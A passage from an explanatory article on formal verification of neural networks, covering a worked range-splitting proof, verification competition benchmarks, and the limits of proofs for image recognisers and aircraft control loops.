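and suppose the tester wants to prove that y stays below 1.5 when x is between 0 and 2. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the simplest bound is that y is at most 2, which isn't enough. The tool then splits the range at x = 1. Below 1 the second unit is off and y equals x, which is at most 1. Above 1 both units are on and y equals x − (x − 1), which is exactly 1. That completes the proof, and it covers every value of x, including all those that a test would have skipped.

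Larger networks need more splits, and the number can grow exponentially. Research groups compare their tools in an annual neural-network verification competition, and the problems in its rounds up to 2025 give a rough idea of what the tools can handle. They still include the collision-avoidance networks, along with image classifiers with a few million weights and small versions of the transformer networks used in language models. The collection has also included an older image classifier with about 138 million weights. For the image classifiers, the proofs typically show that the label of one picture stays the same when its pixels change very slightly, often by no more than one step on a 255-step brightness scale. Tools cannot yet produce useful proofs about language models with billions of weights.

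A proof about one picture is of limited use for the drone's recogniser. To prove that the recogniser finds tanks at dusk, the tester would have to define mathematically which sets of pixels show a tank at dusk, and nobody knows how to do that. Proofs work better for control networks whose inputs are a few physical measurements, because a few ranges of values can cover every situation the network will meet.

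Even a proof that the network always advises a right turn doesn't prove that the aircraft avoids a collision. For that, a tool has to follow the whole control loop and calculate every position the vehicle could reach after each action, and small overestimates accumulate from step to step. Published examples of such proofs typically involve networks with at most a few hundred units, vehicles described by about a dozen quantities or fewer, and a few seconds of motion. Ellis and colleagues likewise considered the number of possible states the main obstacle to scaling up formal methods. Any such proof also depends on the equations of motion, which testers have to check in flight, as the X-62A's load overshoots showed.
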